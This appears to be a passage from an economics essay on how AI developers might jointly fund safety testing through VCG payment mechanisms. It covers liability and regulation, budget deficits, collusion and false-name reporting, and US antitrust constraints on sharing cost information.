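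A simpler option is to make certain tests compulsory by removing "no programme" from the list of outcomes. The operator would then use VCG payments only to choose the tester. In the example, A would still get the job and receive 130. Ausubel and Milgrom describe a similar requirement in procurement, where a buyer might require its suppliers to have twice the capacity it needs, for security.

### Making developers pay for the harm

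The alternative is to change the developers' valuations. If A had to compensate every victim and had the money to do it, the tests would be worth 500 to A. The pool would then fund the tests without a public member.

American lawmakers have been discussing steps in this direction. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a Senate draft with a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

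Making it easier to sue would raise the value a developer places on the tests, but only up to the limit set by its assets. A has $2 billion to lose, so it would still value the tests at 20 even if every victim won in court. Courts may also struggle to trace a harm to a particular model.

A regulator could instead tax the expected harm before it happens. If the tax were 480 lower for a tested model, A would value the tests at 500, even though it could never pay for a $50 billion disaster. This would work only if A could afford the tax and the regulator could estimate how much the tests reduced the risk.

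### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

Even unlimited liability wouldn't be enough if A were too optimistic. Suppose A would have to pay the full $50 billion but mistakenly believes the tests would cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. It would then truthfully report that it values them at 50. With B's and C's 10 each, the total would be 70, so the operator would cancel the programme, which costs 100.

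*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) is about this kind of disagreement. In the paper's model, a developer can first release an AI system to a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. The developer then either releases it to everybody or withdraws it. The developer earns money from sales, but much of the harm falls on other people. Developers are at least as optimistic about that harm as the regulator, who can't observe their beliefs.

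A tax on actual harm can fail when the developer expects less harm than the regulator does. Suppose each user pays 10 for the system and the regulator expects each user to cause harm of 12 to other people, so the regulator would rather withdraw the system. A developer that agrees about the harm expects to lose 2 per user after tax, so it withdraws the system. A developer that expects harm of only 3 expects to gain 7 per user, so it releases the system.

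Charging 12 per user in advance would stop both developers from releasing the system to everybody, but it would not make them choose the right number of test users. An optimistic developer thinks the test will probably go well and lead to a profitable release, so it values the test too highly and includes too many users. The regulator could correct this with a higher tax for optimists if it knew who they were. If it asked developers what they believed, optimists would pretend to be pessimistic to reduce their tax. With the same rate for everybody, the regulator can only get the number of test users right on average.

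Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule with two stages:

1. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it allows a test release and limits the number of users.
2. After seeing the results, the regulator either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants at least as many test users as the regulator does and so uses as many as the limit allows. The rule produces the best outcome for society, judged by the regulator's beliefs.

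Limited liability doesn't undermine the rule either. In an appendix to an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) analyse taxes that can't exceed the developer's sales revenue. Taxes on actual harm then fail at both stages. Taxes on expected harm still work at the second stage, but at the first stage the developer tests on too many users because it doesn't pay for all the harm the test might cause. Limiting the number of test users avoids this.

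The result depends on the regulator's judgement, because a regulator that is wrong about the risk will set the wrong limit. It also requires the developer to be able to withdraw the system. If a release is irreversible, as when a developer publishes a system for anyone to download, the best policy in the paper's model is to allow or forbid it at the start. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability for actual harm can work well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risks, and courts can enforce the damages. They also show that the regulator could get the same result as the two-stage rule with an unusual tax that confiscates a developer's revenue if it exceeds the limit.

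Developers have started to make limited releases voluntarily. The paper's example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, meant to produce information about risks before a wider release. The Senate draft would let the government block models, which would give it something like the second stage.

If a rule like this required A to pass a test before releasing its model, A would value the test for the profit from the release as well as for the hazards it might reveal. This could easily make the members' valuations large enough to fund the tests, but it could also lead the pool to choose weak ones. Suppose a release is worth 300 to A, and A has a 90% chance of passing an easy test and a 60% chance of passing a strict one. The easy test is worth 270 to A and the strict one 180. If the tests cost the same and the other members don't care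 which one the pool uses, VCG payments will get A to report these figures truthfully and the operator will choose the easy test. The regulator would therefore have to set the standard itself and let the pool decide who should run the tests.

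## Who covers the deficit, and why a developer would join

In the main example, the operator pays A $5 million and collects $1 million from B, so somebody has to supply the other $4 million. If the operator charges developers according to their reports, they have a reason to lie. If it charges a fixed fee, some developers may owe more than the tests are worth to them and refuse to join.

The size of the deficit follows from the payment formula. Member i receives Oᵢ(d) − Nᵢ, the others' total with it minus their best total without it. Adding this up over all n members counts each member's valuation n − 1 times, so

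deficit = (n − 1)W − Σᵢ Nᵢ

where W is the total gain of the whole group. In the example this is 2 × 3 − (0 + 0 + 2) = 4.

A more valuable programme can make the deficit larger. If B valued the tests at 10 instead of 4, A would receive 11 and B would still pay 1. The operator would be 10 short, which is more than the tests cost.

An extra member can also increase the deficit. If only A and B belonged to the pool, A would receive 4 and B would pay 2, leaving a deficit of 2. Adding C raises the group's gain by 1 and the deficit by 2. Ausubel and Milgrom found the same effect in auctions. In their example, one bidder is willing to pay $2 billion for a pair of licences, and two others are each willing to pay $2 billion for a single licence. The two others win and pay nothing, but the seller would have collected $2 billion if one of them had stayed away.

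### Charging every member up front

Clarke's rule, which charges each member 3 up front and A a further 1, turns the deficit into a surplus:

| Rule | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff | Pool's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge up front | 3 | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Charge of 3 each | 3 | 1 | −2 | +1 |

But C would now rather have no programme at all.

Now suppose members can leave and still see the results, because the operator publishes them. C leaves, and A and B owe 4.5 each. The programme still passes, since it is worth 11 to them together, but B would be paying 4.5 for something worth 4. If B leaves too, A would have to pay 9 for something worth 7, so A cancels the tests. B does better by leaving, since it ends up with 0 instead of −0.5. The pool then collapses, and the three developers together lose a gain of 3.

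VCG payments without the up-front charge don't cause this collapse, even if the results are public. A member's presence changes the plan only if the change raises the group's total, and the member keeps the whole increase, so no member would do better as an outsider. C gets 1 either way, and B would lose 3 by leaving because the tests would not happen. But this works only if someone else pays the 4.

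### Keeping the results from non-members

Withholding the results from developers that leave doesn't stop the pool with equal shares from collapsing. C would still rather go without the results than pay 3 for something worth 1 to it, and B would still leave after C.

Withholding the results from nonmembers does help when each member's charge is less than the results are worth to it. Suppose the fixed shares are 6 for A, 2.5 for B and 0.5 for C. Everyone gains, and nobody's report changes the decision, so there are no further charges and the pool breaks even. C would still leave if the results were public, because A and B would go ahead without it and C would save 0.5, but it stays if the operator withholds them from nonmembers.

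The difference is larger in a bigger pool. Suppose ten developers each value the tests at 4 and share the cost of 9 equally, at 0.9 each. If the results are public, any one developer can leave without endangering the programme. Developers will keep leaving until three are left, paying 3 each. The last three stay because two developers would not pay 9 for tests worth 8 to them in total. If non-members get nothing, all ten have a reason to stay.

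The operator can't set such charges reliably, because it doesn't know how much each developer values the results. If they were worth only 0.3 to C, a charge of 0.5 would keep C from joining. C's model would then go untested, and C might release it with a flaw that the programme would have found. C's valuation includes only its own losses. In the earlier bankruptcy example, the developer's own stake was 4% of what the tests were worth to society. At that ratio, tests worth 0.3 to C would be worth 7.5 to society, and a charge of 0.5 would prevent them.

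The operator could give outsiders urgent warnings and keep the detailed results for members, but each warning reduces what membership is worth. If C valued the warnings and detailed results together at 1, and the warnings alone at 0.6, it would pay at most 0.4 for the rest.

The pool may also harm developers that stay out. Krishna and Perry (1998), in *Efficient Mechanism Design*, allow for this by letting a member's payoff from staying out depend on the outcome. Suppose C would lose 4 because customers would avoid it if A and B could advertise tested models and C could not. C would then pay up to 5 to join. The operator could cover the whole deficit by charging C a fee of 4, and A and B would keep their payoffs of 3. C would join willingly but end up 3 worse off than if the pool had never existed. A smaller developer could reasonably complain about such a pool, much as the head of Cohere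 complained about the planned Standards Authority.

### Why no formula always balances the books

Green and Laffont proved that no payment rule can always make the efficient choice, make truthful reporting a dominant strategy and balance the budget exactly. We can show why with a pool of two developers, leaving out C and assuming everyone knows that A's cost is 9. The table shows the group's gain when each developer places one of two possible values on the programme.

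| | B values it at 4 | B values it at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A values it at 3 | 0 | 2 |
| A values it at 7 | 2 | 6 |

If values can vary continuously, Holmström's theorem requires a Groves mechanism, so each developer receives the other's valuation minus a deduction that depends only on the other's report. The two valuations add up to the group's gain, so the budget balances only if the two deductions also add up to that gain.

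One deduction depends only on A's report, so it is fixed within each row. The other depends only on B's report, so moving from the left column to the right changes the total deduction by the same amount in both rows. But the gain rises by 2 in the top row and by 4 in the bottom row, so no deductions can match it in all four cases. A similar test on eight cases shows that the same is true with C included.

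The theorem means that no rule chosen in advance will balance for every set of reports. Balance is still possible in particular cases, as with the shares of 6, 2.5 and 0.5.

The pool can balance its budget if it gives up some efficiency. In *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste*, Cavallo describes a proposal by Boi Faltings to ignore some members' reports when making the decision and give those members the surplus. Suppose each developer would pay 3 for tests that are worth 7 to A, 1 to B and nothing to C. If the operator ignores C's report, it funds the tests, because A gains 4 after paying its share and B loses only 2. A then pays C a further 2. The budget balances, but the group has spent 9 on tests worth 8.

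### What voluntary members will pay

The payments can balance exactly if reporting truthfully only has to be each member's best choice on average, but usually not if members are also free to stay out.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved this for one seller and one buyer in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). To apply their result to testing, suppose A has no use for the tests but could run them for B. A's cost and B's value are independent, and each is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10. The tests should go ahead whenever B's value exceeds A's cost. Under VCG, A would then receive B's full value and B would pay only A's cost, so the deficit would equal the entire gain from the tests, an average of 1.67.

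No other efficient rule that both would accept needs a smaller average subsidy. Let F(t) be the probability that A's cost is below t, and G(t) the probability that B's value is below t. The smallest subsidy is

∫ F(t)[1 − G(t)] dt

taken over the range where costs and values overlap. For the numbers above it is 10/6, or 1.67.

The theorem depends on this overlap. If B's value were always above 8 and A's cost always below 7, they could agree on a price of 7.5 without reporting anything. The theorem also requires costs and values that can vary continuously. In the paper's counterexample, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 leads to trade exactly when trade is efficient.

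Without a subsidy, the best rule runs the tests only when B's value exceeds A's cost by at least 2.5. A and B can achieve this by each naming a price and splitting the difference if B's is higher. In one equilibrium, they shade their true figures by just enough to produce this result. They keep about 84% of the average gain (1.41 instead of 1.67) because the many worthwhile tests they give up have only small gains.

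This supports Rothkopf's objection that VCG has no source of money for its deficit. A tax to cover the deficit would cause inefficiencies of its own, and a less efficient rule that needed less tax might be better overall. In the example, the subsidy costs 1.67 on average and raises the gain by 0.26, so it is worthwhile only if raising each dollar wastes less than about 16 cents.

Krishna and Perry extended the analysis to many members and outcomes, using a version of VCG that takes account of what the operator already knows. For each member, the operator finds the possible valuation that would make that member most reluctant to join, and sets the charge so that a member with that valuation just breaks even. If members' private information is independent, this version collects at least as much from each member, on average, as any other efficient rule that members would accept. An efficient,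 voluntary rule with a balanced budget therefore exists only if this version collects at least as much as it pays out, on average.

Suppose everyone knows that A's cost is 9 and that the tests are worth at least 6 to A, at least 2 to B, and possibly nothing to C. The operator can then pay A 3 instead of 5 and charge B 2 instead of 1, which reduces the deficit from 4 to 1. If the tests were certain to be worth at least 3 to B, the operator could charge B 3 and break even. But the minimum values would then add up to A's cost of 9, so everyone would already know that the tests were worth funding.

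If every member's value could be as low as zero, the deficit is unavoidable. Let g be the amount by which the members' total value exceeds the cost. A member with value vᵢ then bears a net cost of vᵢ − g, or nothing if g is larger than vᵢ. In the main example g is 3, so A bears 4, B bears 1 and C bears nothing, which covers 5 of the total cost of 9. The members cover the full cost only when g is zero, meaning their total value equals the cost.

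### Returning a surplus

A pool that charges members up front may collect too much, and refunding the extra money equally would give members a reason to misreport. Suppose four developers want the same slot in a shared testing laboratory and value it at 10, 8, 5 and 4. The first wins and pays the second-highest bid, 8. If the pool refunds that payment equally, each developer gets back 2, and the second could raise its refund by almost 0.5 by bidding 9.9 instead of 8.

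Cavallo avoids this by making each refund independent of the recipient's report:

refund to i = Sᵢ/n

Here Sᵢ is the smallest surplus VCG could collect given the others' reports, whatever i reports. For a single slot, this is the second-highest bid among the other developers. The first two developers get back 5/4 each and the last two get back 8/4 each. These refunds total 6.5, leaving 1.5 of the original 8. The refunds can never total more than the actual surplus, because no Sᵢ is larger than that surplus.

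Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, looked for the formula that leaves the least money over in the worst case. Each bidder's refund is a weighted sum of the others' bids:

refund to i = c₁S₁ + c₂S₂ + … + cₙ₋₁Sₙ₋₁

where Sⱼ now stands for the j-th highest bid among the others. Cavallo's rule sets c₂ to 1/n and the other weights to zero. Guo and Conitzer choose the weights that return the largest guaranteed share without creating a deficit or making anyone worse off. Guo (2009), in a lecture on the paper, gives the share left over in the worst case:

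| Bidders | Cavallo's rule | Guo and Conitzer's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 27% |
| 6 | 33% | 16% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.8% |
| 15 | 13% | 0.085% |

These figures are for one item. If bidders want several units and value extra units more than earlier ones, no such rule can guarantee any refund. A pool could have this problem if a few hours on a test machine are useless but a full week is valuable.

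Refunds also work poorly for a programme that all members share. Under Cavallo's rule, they are always zero when the pool decides whether to fund one project with equal cost shares. In the example, if B reported a value of 9, the programme would go ahead whichever single member was missing, so nobody would pay a further charge. The smallest possible surplus given A's and C's reports is therefore zero, and B gets no refund. A could also bring the surplus to zero by reporting zero, and C by reporting 3, so they get no refund either.

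In *Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems*, Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues found the best worst-case rule for three members. Suppose the tests were worth just over 9 to A and nothing to B and C. Clarke's rule would charge A its share of 3 plus another 6, leaving a surplus of about 6, which the new rule halves. But if the values are 7, 4 and 1, the surplus is 1 under both rules, and the new rule moves some money from A and C to B, raising C's loss from 2 to about 2.17. Limiting waste in the worst case therefore doesn't necessarily make membership more attractive to the developer that is about to leave.

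### Paying members for their average effect on others

Kenneth Arrow and, independently, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found an efficient rule that balances exactly. It is called the expected-externality mechanism. Let eᵢ be the average total of the others' valuations given i's report, taken over everything the others might truthfully report. Member i then receives

eᵢ − [1/(n − 1)] Σⱼ≠ᵢ eⱼ

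Each member receives a reward based on its average effect on the others, whereas VCG uses its actual effect. The other members split the cost of that reward equally, so all the payments add up to zero. Since a member's report can't change what it owes towards the others' rewards, it does best on average by reporting truthfully.

Suppose everyone knows that A's cost is 9 and C's value is 1. A's value is equally likely to be 7 or 3, and B's is equally likely to be 4 or 0. The tests should run only if A's value is 7 and B's is 4. If A reports 7, the tests have an even chance of running, and they would be worth a combined 5 to B and C, so A's term is 2.5. If B reports 4, the tests have an even chance of running, in which case A loses 2 and C gains 1, so B's term is −0.5. C's term is 0.5.

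| A's value | B's value | Tests run? | A's payoff | B's payoff | C's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Yes | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0 | No | 2.25 | −1.50 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | No | 0 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | No | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |

If B knows that the tests are worth nothing to it, it expects to lose 0.875 on average and will not join. Myerson and Satterthwaite make the same criticism of the mechanism. (A fixed price would do better here: B could pay A 2.5 whenever both wanted the tests. But that relies on each developer having only two possible values.)

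B might accept if it had to decide before learning its value. At that point the three developers together expect to gain 0.75, and a fixed payment of 0.375 from A to B would give each developer an expected gain of 0.25. They could sign a contract years ahead, before they knew which hazards would matter to them. The contract would have to be binding, because if B learned that its value was zero, it would expect to lose 0.5 even with the extra payment and would want to leave.

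The mechanism also requires the members and the operator to agree on the probabilities. Suppose A knows there is only a 10% chance that B's value is 4, but the operator still believes it is 50%. If A's own value is 3, reporting 7 earns it a reward of 2.5 and carries a 10% chance of losing 6 on the tests, so A gains 1.9 on average by lying. Developers could easily disagree by that much about a new kind of hazard. Cavallo warns that estimating the probabilities from the mechanism's own earlier rounds can cause further incentive problems.

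The method suits a pool that only divides something it already owns, such as time on its computers. Krishna and Perry show that if no member can lose from any allocation, and outsiders get nothing, suitable fixed side payments make the mechanism acceptable to everyone. A pool that has to pay for new tests can't rely on that result.

### Would a subsidy or compulsory membership settle it?

A government or foundation could cover the deficit of 4 and so get tests that cost 9 for less than half the price. This would be worthwhile for the funder if the tests were worth more than 4 to people outside the pool, after allowing for the cost of raising the funds. But one such programme would use 40% of the annual budget of the US government's testing center.

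The funder would also have to promise to cover whatever deficit the reports produced. Suppose it offers at most 2, and the operator cancels any programme that would need more. If everyone is truthful, the deficit is 4 and the operator cancels the tests. If B reports a value of 2 instead of 4, A receives 3, B pays 1 and the deficit is 2, so the tests go ahead and B gains 3 from its lie. If the promise were unlimited, however, members could agree to exaggerate their values and enlarge the deficit.

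A funder that wanted a predictable bill could accept a weaker guarantee than truthful reporting as a dominant strategy. The subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated can be a lump sum. When A runs tests only for B, the funder could pay 1.67 every time, instead of covering a VCG deficit anywhere from 0 to 10. The payment rule would then depend on agreed probabilities, as it does in the expected-externality mechanism.

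Compulsory membership would remove the need for a subsidy. If the law required all three developers to belong, the operator could charge each of them 3, and C could not start the collapse by leaving. FINRA, the model for the planned Standards Authority, is a precedent because US brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join it.

If C were compelled to join, it would still lose 2. This may be acceptable if the developers take turns gaining the most. A developer that was in A's position for one programme, B's for the next and C's for a third would gain 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 overall, and might join voluntarily if it had to commit to all three. But a small company with a narrow product might be in C's position every time. Over ten programmes it would lose 20 to pay for tests that mostly benefited its larger competitors. The law could set its share lower, perhaps according to revenue,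 though revenue may be a poor guide to what a particular test is worth to it. A national law would also not cover developers abroad, who would gain a cost advantage over members by not paying the charges.

Compulsion does not get around Green and Laffont's theorem either. The operator would still have a surplus of 1 in the example, and could not return the full surplus to the members in every case without giving them a reason to misreport. It could give the money to independent evaluators who had no say in the members' reports or in the choice of tests.

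## Collusion, repeated rounds and the disclosure of costs

The proof that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy applies to one member choosing its report alone, in a single round. It doesn't cover two members that plan their reports together, or a member that will face the same rivals again next year. Both situations are likely in an industry with only a few large developers.

### Two members that lie together

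In the main example, suppose C reports that the programme is worth $7 million to it instead of $1 million. A still runs the tests, so only the payments change. B and C now appear to gain $11 million from A's work, so A receives $11 million instead of $5 million. A and C now appear willing to fund the tests without B, so B's charge falls from $1 million to zero. C still pays nothing, because A and B would go ahead without it.

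| | All truthful | C reports 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A's payoff | 3 | 9 |
| B's payoff | 3 | 4 |
| C's payoff | 1 | 1 |
| Pool's deficit | 4 | 11 |

The tests still produce a gain of only 3. The members' extra 7 comes from whoever covers the deficit.

C's payoff is 1 whether or not it agrees, so A could persuade it with a small share of the 6 that A gains. C risks a loss only if it misjudges how much the others value the tests. If A valued the tests at 3 instead of 7, they would be worth 8 in total and should not go ahead. C's false report would get them funded anyway, and C would pay 2 for results worth 1. C could remove that risk by talking briefly with A beforehand.

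If C alone exaggerates its value, A's payment can't rise above 13, because B could do the work for that much. But B and C can also overstate their testing costs, and they lose nothing by doing so as long as A is the tester. If C reported a value of 100, and B and C both reported costs of 200, A would receive 104 for work that costs it 9.

Conspiracies often fail because someone cheats, but Rothkopf explains why cheating is less likely in a second-price auction. Suppose one bidder values an item at $100 and another values it at $90, and the first promises the second a bribe for bidding no more than $10. The first still bids $100, so if the second breaks the deal and bids $90, it loses both the auction and the bribe. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the first bidder would have to bid $10 to profit from the deal, and the second could then take the item for $11.

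In the pool, A can tell from its own payment whether C kept its promise. It could then reward C through a discount on an unrelated contract. C has to trust A to do this, but if A doesn't, C can go back to reporting 1 in the next round. Developers that take turns as the tester wouldn't need bribes, since each could exaggerate its value whenever another had the job. The six companies in the White House accord have promised to meet regularly. They have good reasons to, but the meetings would also give them chances to arrange this kind of collusion.

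All three members gain less from colluding if they pay for the tests themselves. Under Clarke's rule, with a charge of 3 each, the most they could save together is A's further charge of 1. But two members can still profit at the expense of the third. Suppose the tests cost 9 and are worth 3.5 each to A and B and nothing to C. Their total value is only 7, so the operator should reject them. If A alone reports 7, the tests go ahead, but A pays a further 2.5 because its report changed the decision. If A and B both report 7, neither report changes the decision on its own, so neither pays anything extra. After the charge of 3, A and B gain 0.5 each, and C loses 3.

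Ausubel and Milgrom describe an auction with the same weakness. One bidder would pay $2 billion for a pair of licences, and two others would pay $0.5 billion each for a single licence. The first should win. But if the other two each bid $2 billion, they each win a licence and pay nothing.

### One company under two names

A developer can manipulate the payments alone if it can join the pool twice. Suppose A's subsidiary joins as a fourth member and reports a value of 6, although it has no use for the results. A again receives 11, and the subsidiary pays nothing. B could avoid its charge of 1 by splitting into two members that each report a value of 4.

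Auction theorists call this false-name bidding. In Rothkopf's example, one bidder offers $2 for a set of three items and another values the set at $3. If the second bidder bids honestly, it wins and pays $2. If it instead registers under three names and bids $1 for a different item under each, it wins all three and pays nothing.

The operator would also have to watch for developers that own shares in one another. If C owned a tenth of A, it would gain 0.6 by reporting 7 instead of 1, without a false name or any agreement. Google owns part of Anthropic, so this is a realistic concern. The operator could make linked companies submit one joint report, but they might have a reason to hide the link. For example, A and B have a combined payoff of 6 as separate members but would get only 3 if they reported jointly, because VCG payments would no longer credit each of them with the whole gain.

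For the same reason, VCG payments can discourage useful mergers. A and B would lose by merging unless the merger saved them more than 3. Ausubel and Milgrom give a similar case in which two bidders would each win a licence for nothing. If they merged, they would have to pay $2 billion, so merging would be worthwhile only if it created more than that in new value.

The effect is reversed for developers that compete to be the tester. Suppose only C wants the tests, which are worth 20 to it. A gets the job and receives 13, because B could do it for 13. If A and B merge, the next-cheapest tester is C at 15, so the merged company receives 15.

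Ausubel and Milgrom found that false names, joint lies by losing bidders and the penalty on mergers are ruled out if every bidder treats the items as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never makes the bidder want less of another. If even one bidder does not, the other bidders can have values that cause all three problems. A shared test programme is close to the opposite of the substitutes case, since A's contribution is useful only if B also contributes.

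### How a truthful report can hurt later

VCG payments make truthful reporting the best strategy in any single round. Rothkopf uses an example from a 2005 paper by A. I. Juda to show why it may not be the best strategy in a sequence of auctions. Alice needs a ton of sand before Wednesday and values it at $1,000. There is a second-price auction for a ton on Monday and another on Tuesday. If Alice expects to pay $600 on Tuesday, she shouldn't bid more than $600 on Monday. Her best bid depends on how much competition she expects, so she has no dominant strategy.

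A developer with a single testing team would face the same problem. Suppose A can run only one programme this year and expects a payoff of 4 from a programme the pool will consider in the spring. Taking an autumn job that costs 9 would then cost A 13, including the lost payoff, and that figure depends on what B and C will report in the spring. Juda and Parkes (2006) suggest using options to deal with such sequences. The pool could also decide on both programmes at once if members already knew what the spring tests would cost and be worth.

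The operator may also use old reports to set new payments. If it knows A's value and cost, it can pay A just enough to break even. Suppose A's value and cost stay the same next year. If A reports its true cost of 9 now, the operator will pay it 2 next year, leaving A a payoff of zero. If A reports 11 now, its payoff this year is still 3, and the operator will pay it 4 next year, leaving A a payoff of 2. The operator could prevent this by promising never to use old reports, but a funder that wanted a smaller deficit would press it to break the promise.

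Other organizations can take advantage of a truthful report too. Rothkopf imagines a contractor that wins a government project by bidding its true cost, $100 million. It is paid the next-lowest bid, $150 million, so it should make $50 million. But if the government publishes the bids, the banks, unions and licensing boards the contractor deals with will know it has $50 million to spare, and it will be in a weaker position than if it had bid higher.

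A could lose money to its suppliers in the same way. Suppose a dealer in unpublished software flaws learns that A reported a cost of 9 for tests that the pool would have funded at any cost below 12. If the dealer can bargain for half the difference, A loses 1.5, but it would have lost only 0.5 by reporting 11. Rothkopf and two colleagues showed in 1990 that bidders who expect such losses raise their bids until, on average, they have passed on the whole loss, which here would fall on the pool.

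Valuations can be as sensitive as costs. A developer that suddenly puts a high value on tests for biological weapons may reveal to its rivals what its next model can do.

Large gaps between bids and payments can also embarrass whoever runs the auction. New Zealand sold radio spectrum in second-price auctions, and Rothkopf notes that one firm bid NZ$7 million and paid only NZ$5,000. A public funder of the pool could have the opposite problem. If A received 13 for tests that cost it 9, the funder would have to explain why it paid 4 more than the tests cost.

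### An operator that invents reports

Members also have to trust the operator. Rothkopf points out that in a second-price auction with bids of $15 and $10, a dishonest auctioneer can add a false bid of $14 and collect $4 more from the winner. Rothkopf cites a documented case.

A pool operator could take much more because it sees everyone's figures. It could tell A that B and C together value the tests at only 2, and pay A 2 instead of 5. It could also tell B and C that A's cost is 12, and charge them 4 and 1. All three members would break even, and the operator would keep the entire gain of 3. Members that suspected this would shade their reports, much as they did under proportional sharing.

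An independent company could collect the reports, but Rothkopf warns that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because an auctioneer that can guess the top two bids can ask an ally to bid between them. The pool's funder could do something similar. In the version of the example where B values the tests at 14, an ally of the funder could join and offer to run the tests for 9.5, which would cut A's payment from 13 to 9.5.

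Confidential computation could stop the operator from reading or changing reports. Each member encrypts its report, and several separately controlled computers calculate the result without any of them being able to read the figures. Rothkopf wrote in 2007 that cryptography might solve the disclosure problem for simple second-price auctions, but he knew of nobody who had used it that way and of no practical method for VCG in general. A pool with three members and one programme would be much easier to handle, since the calculation is only a few sums and comparisons. Members might have to post a bond so that they don't drop out halfway through.

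Encryption can't hide what developers can infer from their payments. When A receives 5, it learns that B and C reported a total value of 5, and when it receives 13 in the other version, it learns B's exact testing cost. This disclosure also matters for competition law.

### Rivals that report their costs to a common body

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from testing jointly and pooling resources, even when this would clearly do good.

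The cost reports are probably the riskiest part of a VCG pool. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) distinguish exchanges between rivals by whether the information is strategic or routine, recent or historical, and company-specific or aggregated. VCG reports have to be recent and company-specific, because last year's industry average wouldn't show the operator who can run the tests most cheaply now.

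Companies that exchange information through a common body may still break the law. The Justice Department recently settled a case against Agri Stats, which collects data from meat processors. According to the American Action Forum (2026), the company allegedly passed on sensitive information that helped producers raise prices and cut output. The operator of a testing pool, by contrast, would not need to circulate the reports, and testing is only one of the costs of a model. But the payments would still reveal some information.

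The pool could argue that the operator needs to know members' costs to choose a tester. In comments to the agencies, quoted by CEI, Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center proposes that safe harbours exclude exchanges of sensitive information that a collaboration doesn't need. Members don't need one another's figures, so the pool's case would be much stronger if only the operator saw them.

Developers have little official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement, and the Justice Department acknowledged that the withdrawal had left industry without guidance. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), both agencies were still focusing on the exchange of sensitive information. By mid-2026 they had issued nothing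 on AI security, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Its authors' institute advised the sponsors of a bill on the subject.

That bill is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July. It would let companies exchange information, equipment and staff in good faith to test for certain AI risks, including AI's help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. They would have to limit other uses of what they received and, if sued, prove that they had acted only for security. The bill would protect most of what the pool does, but not "exchanges of price or cost information", which VCG payments depend on. It would leave those exchanges under existing law rather than forbid them. A court might not treat a confidential report to an independent operator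 as an exchange between rivals, but the bill doesn't settle this.

The bill would also cover agreements to delay a release, provided the companies first notified the Justice Department. A pool might need that coverage if its members agreed to wait for test results.

Congress may not pass any exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, describes an earlier attempt to add a narrow one to the annual defence bill. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

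Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted official guidance. They were asked about slowing or coordinating releases, which is more restrictive than shared testing. One expert pointed to a history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought a Supreme Court ruling on professional engineers might prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

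Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. According to Just Security, these letters often take months, which is too long for researchers who have just found an urgent flaw. The letters suit a testing pool better, because its founders would need months to write the contract anyway.

A favourable letter wouldn't stop private lawsuits. On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need an antitrust waiver, and they treat this as evidence that the companies knew the risk. A pool whose tests delayed releases could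 face similar accusations, and its requests for legal advice might be cited in the complaint if they became public.

### Audits, penalties and sealed reports

The operator could address false names most directly by requiring every applicant to disclose its owners and counting companies under common control as one member. Rothkopf thinks an auctioneer remains exposed unless it completely controls bidders' identities and the contracts between them. A pool of well-known developers could probably identify its members, but would have much more trouble finding every contract between them.

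Audits could expose B's claimed cost of 200, but an auditor can't easily show that the tests are worth 1 to C and not 7 without a message in which C admits it. The members gain 7 in total from C's lie. If an auditor could prove the lie only 10% of the time, the fines would have to exceed 70, nearly eight times the cost of the tests. A reward for confessing might work better. C would lose only its bribe, so a reward larger than the bribe would give it a reason to report A.

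The operator could also limit the values that members may report, perhaps according to each member's size. If C couldn't report more than 3, its lie would raise A's payment to at most 7. Reporting truthfully would remain a dominant strategy as long as C's true value was within the limit. But if the tests were really worth 5 to C, it would have to understate their value, and the pool might reject a worthwhile programme.

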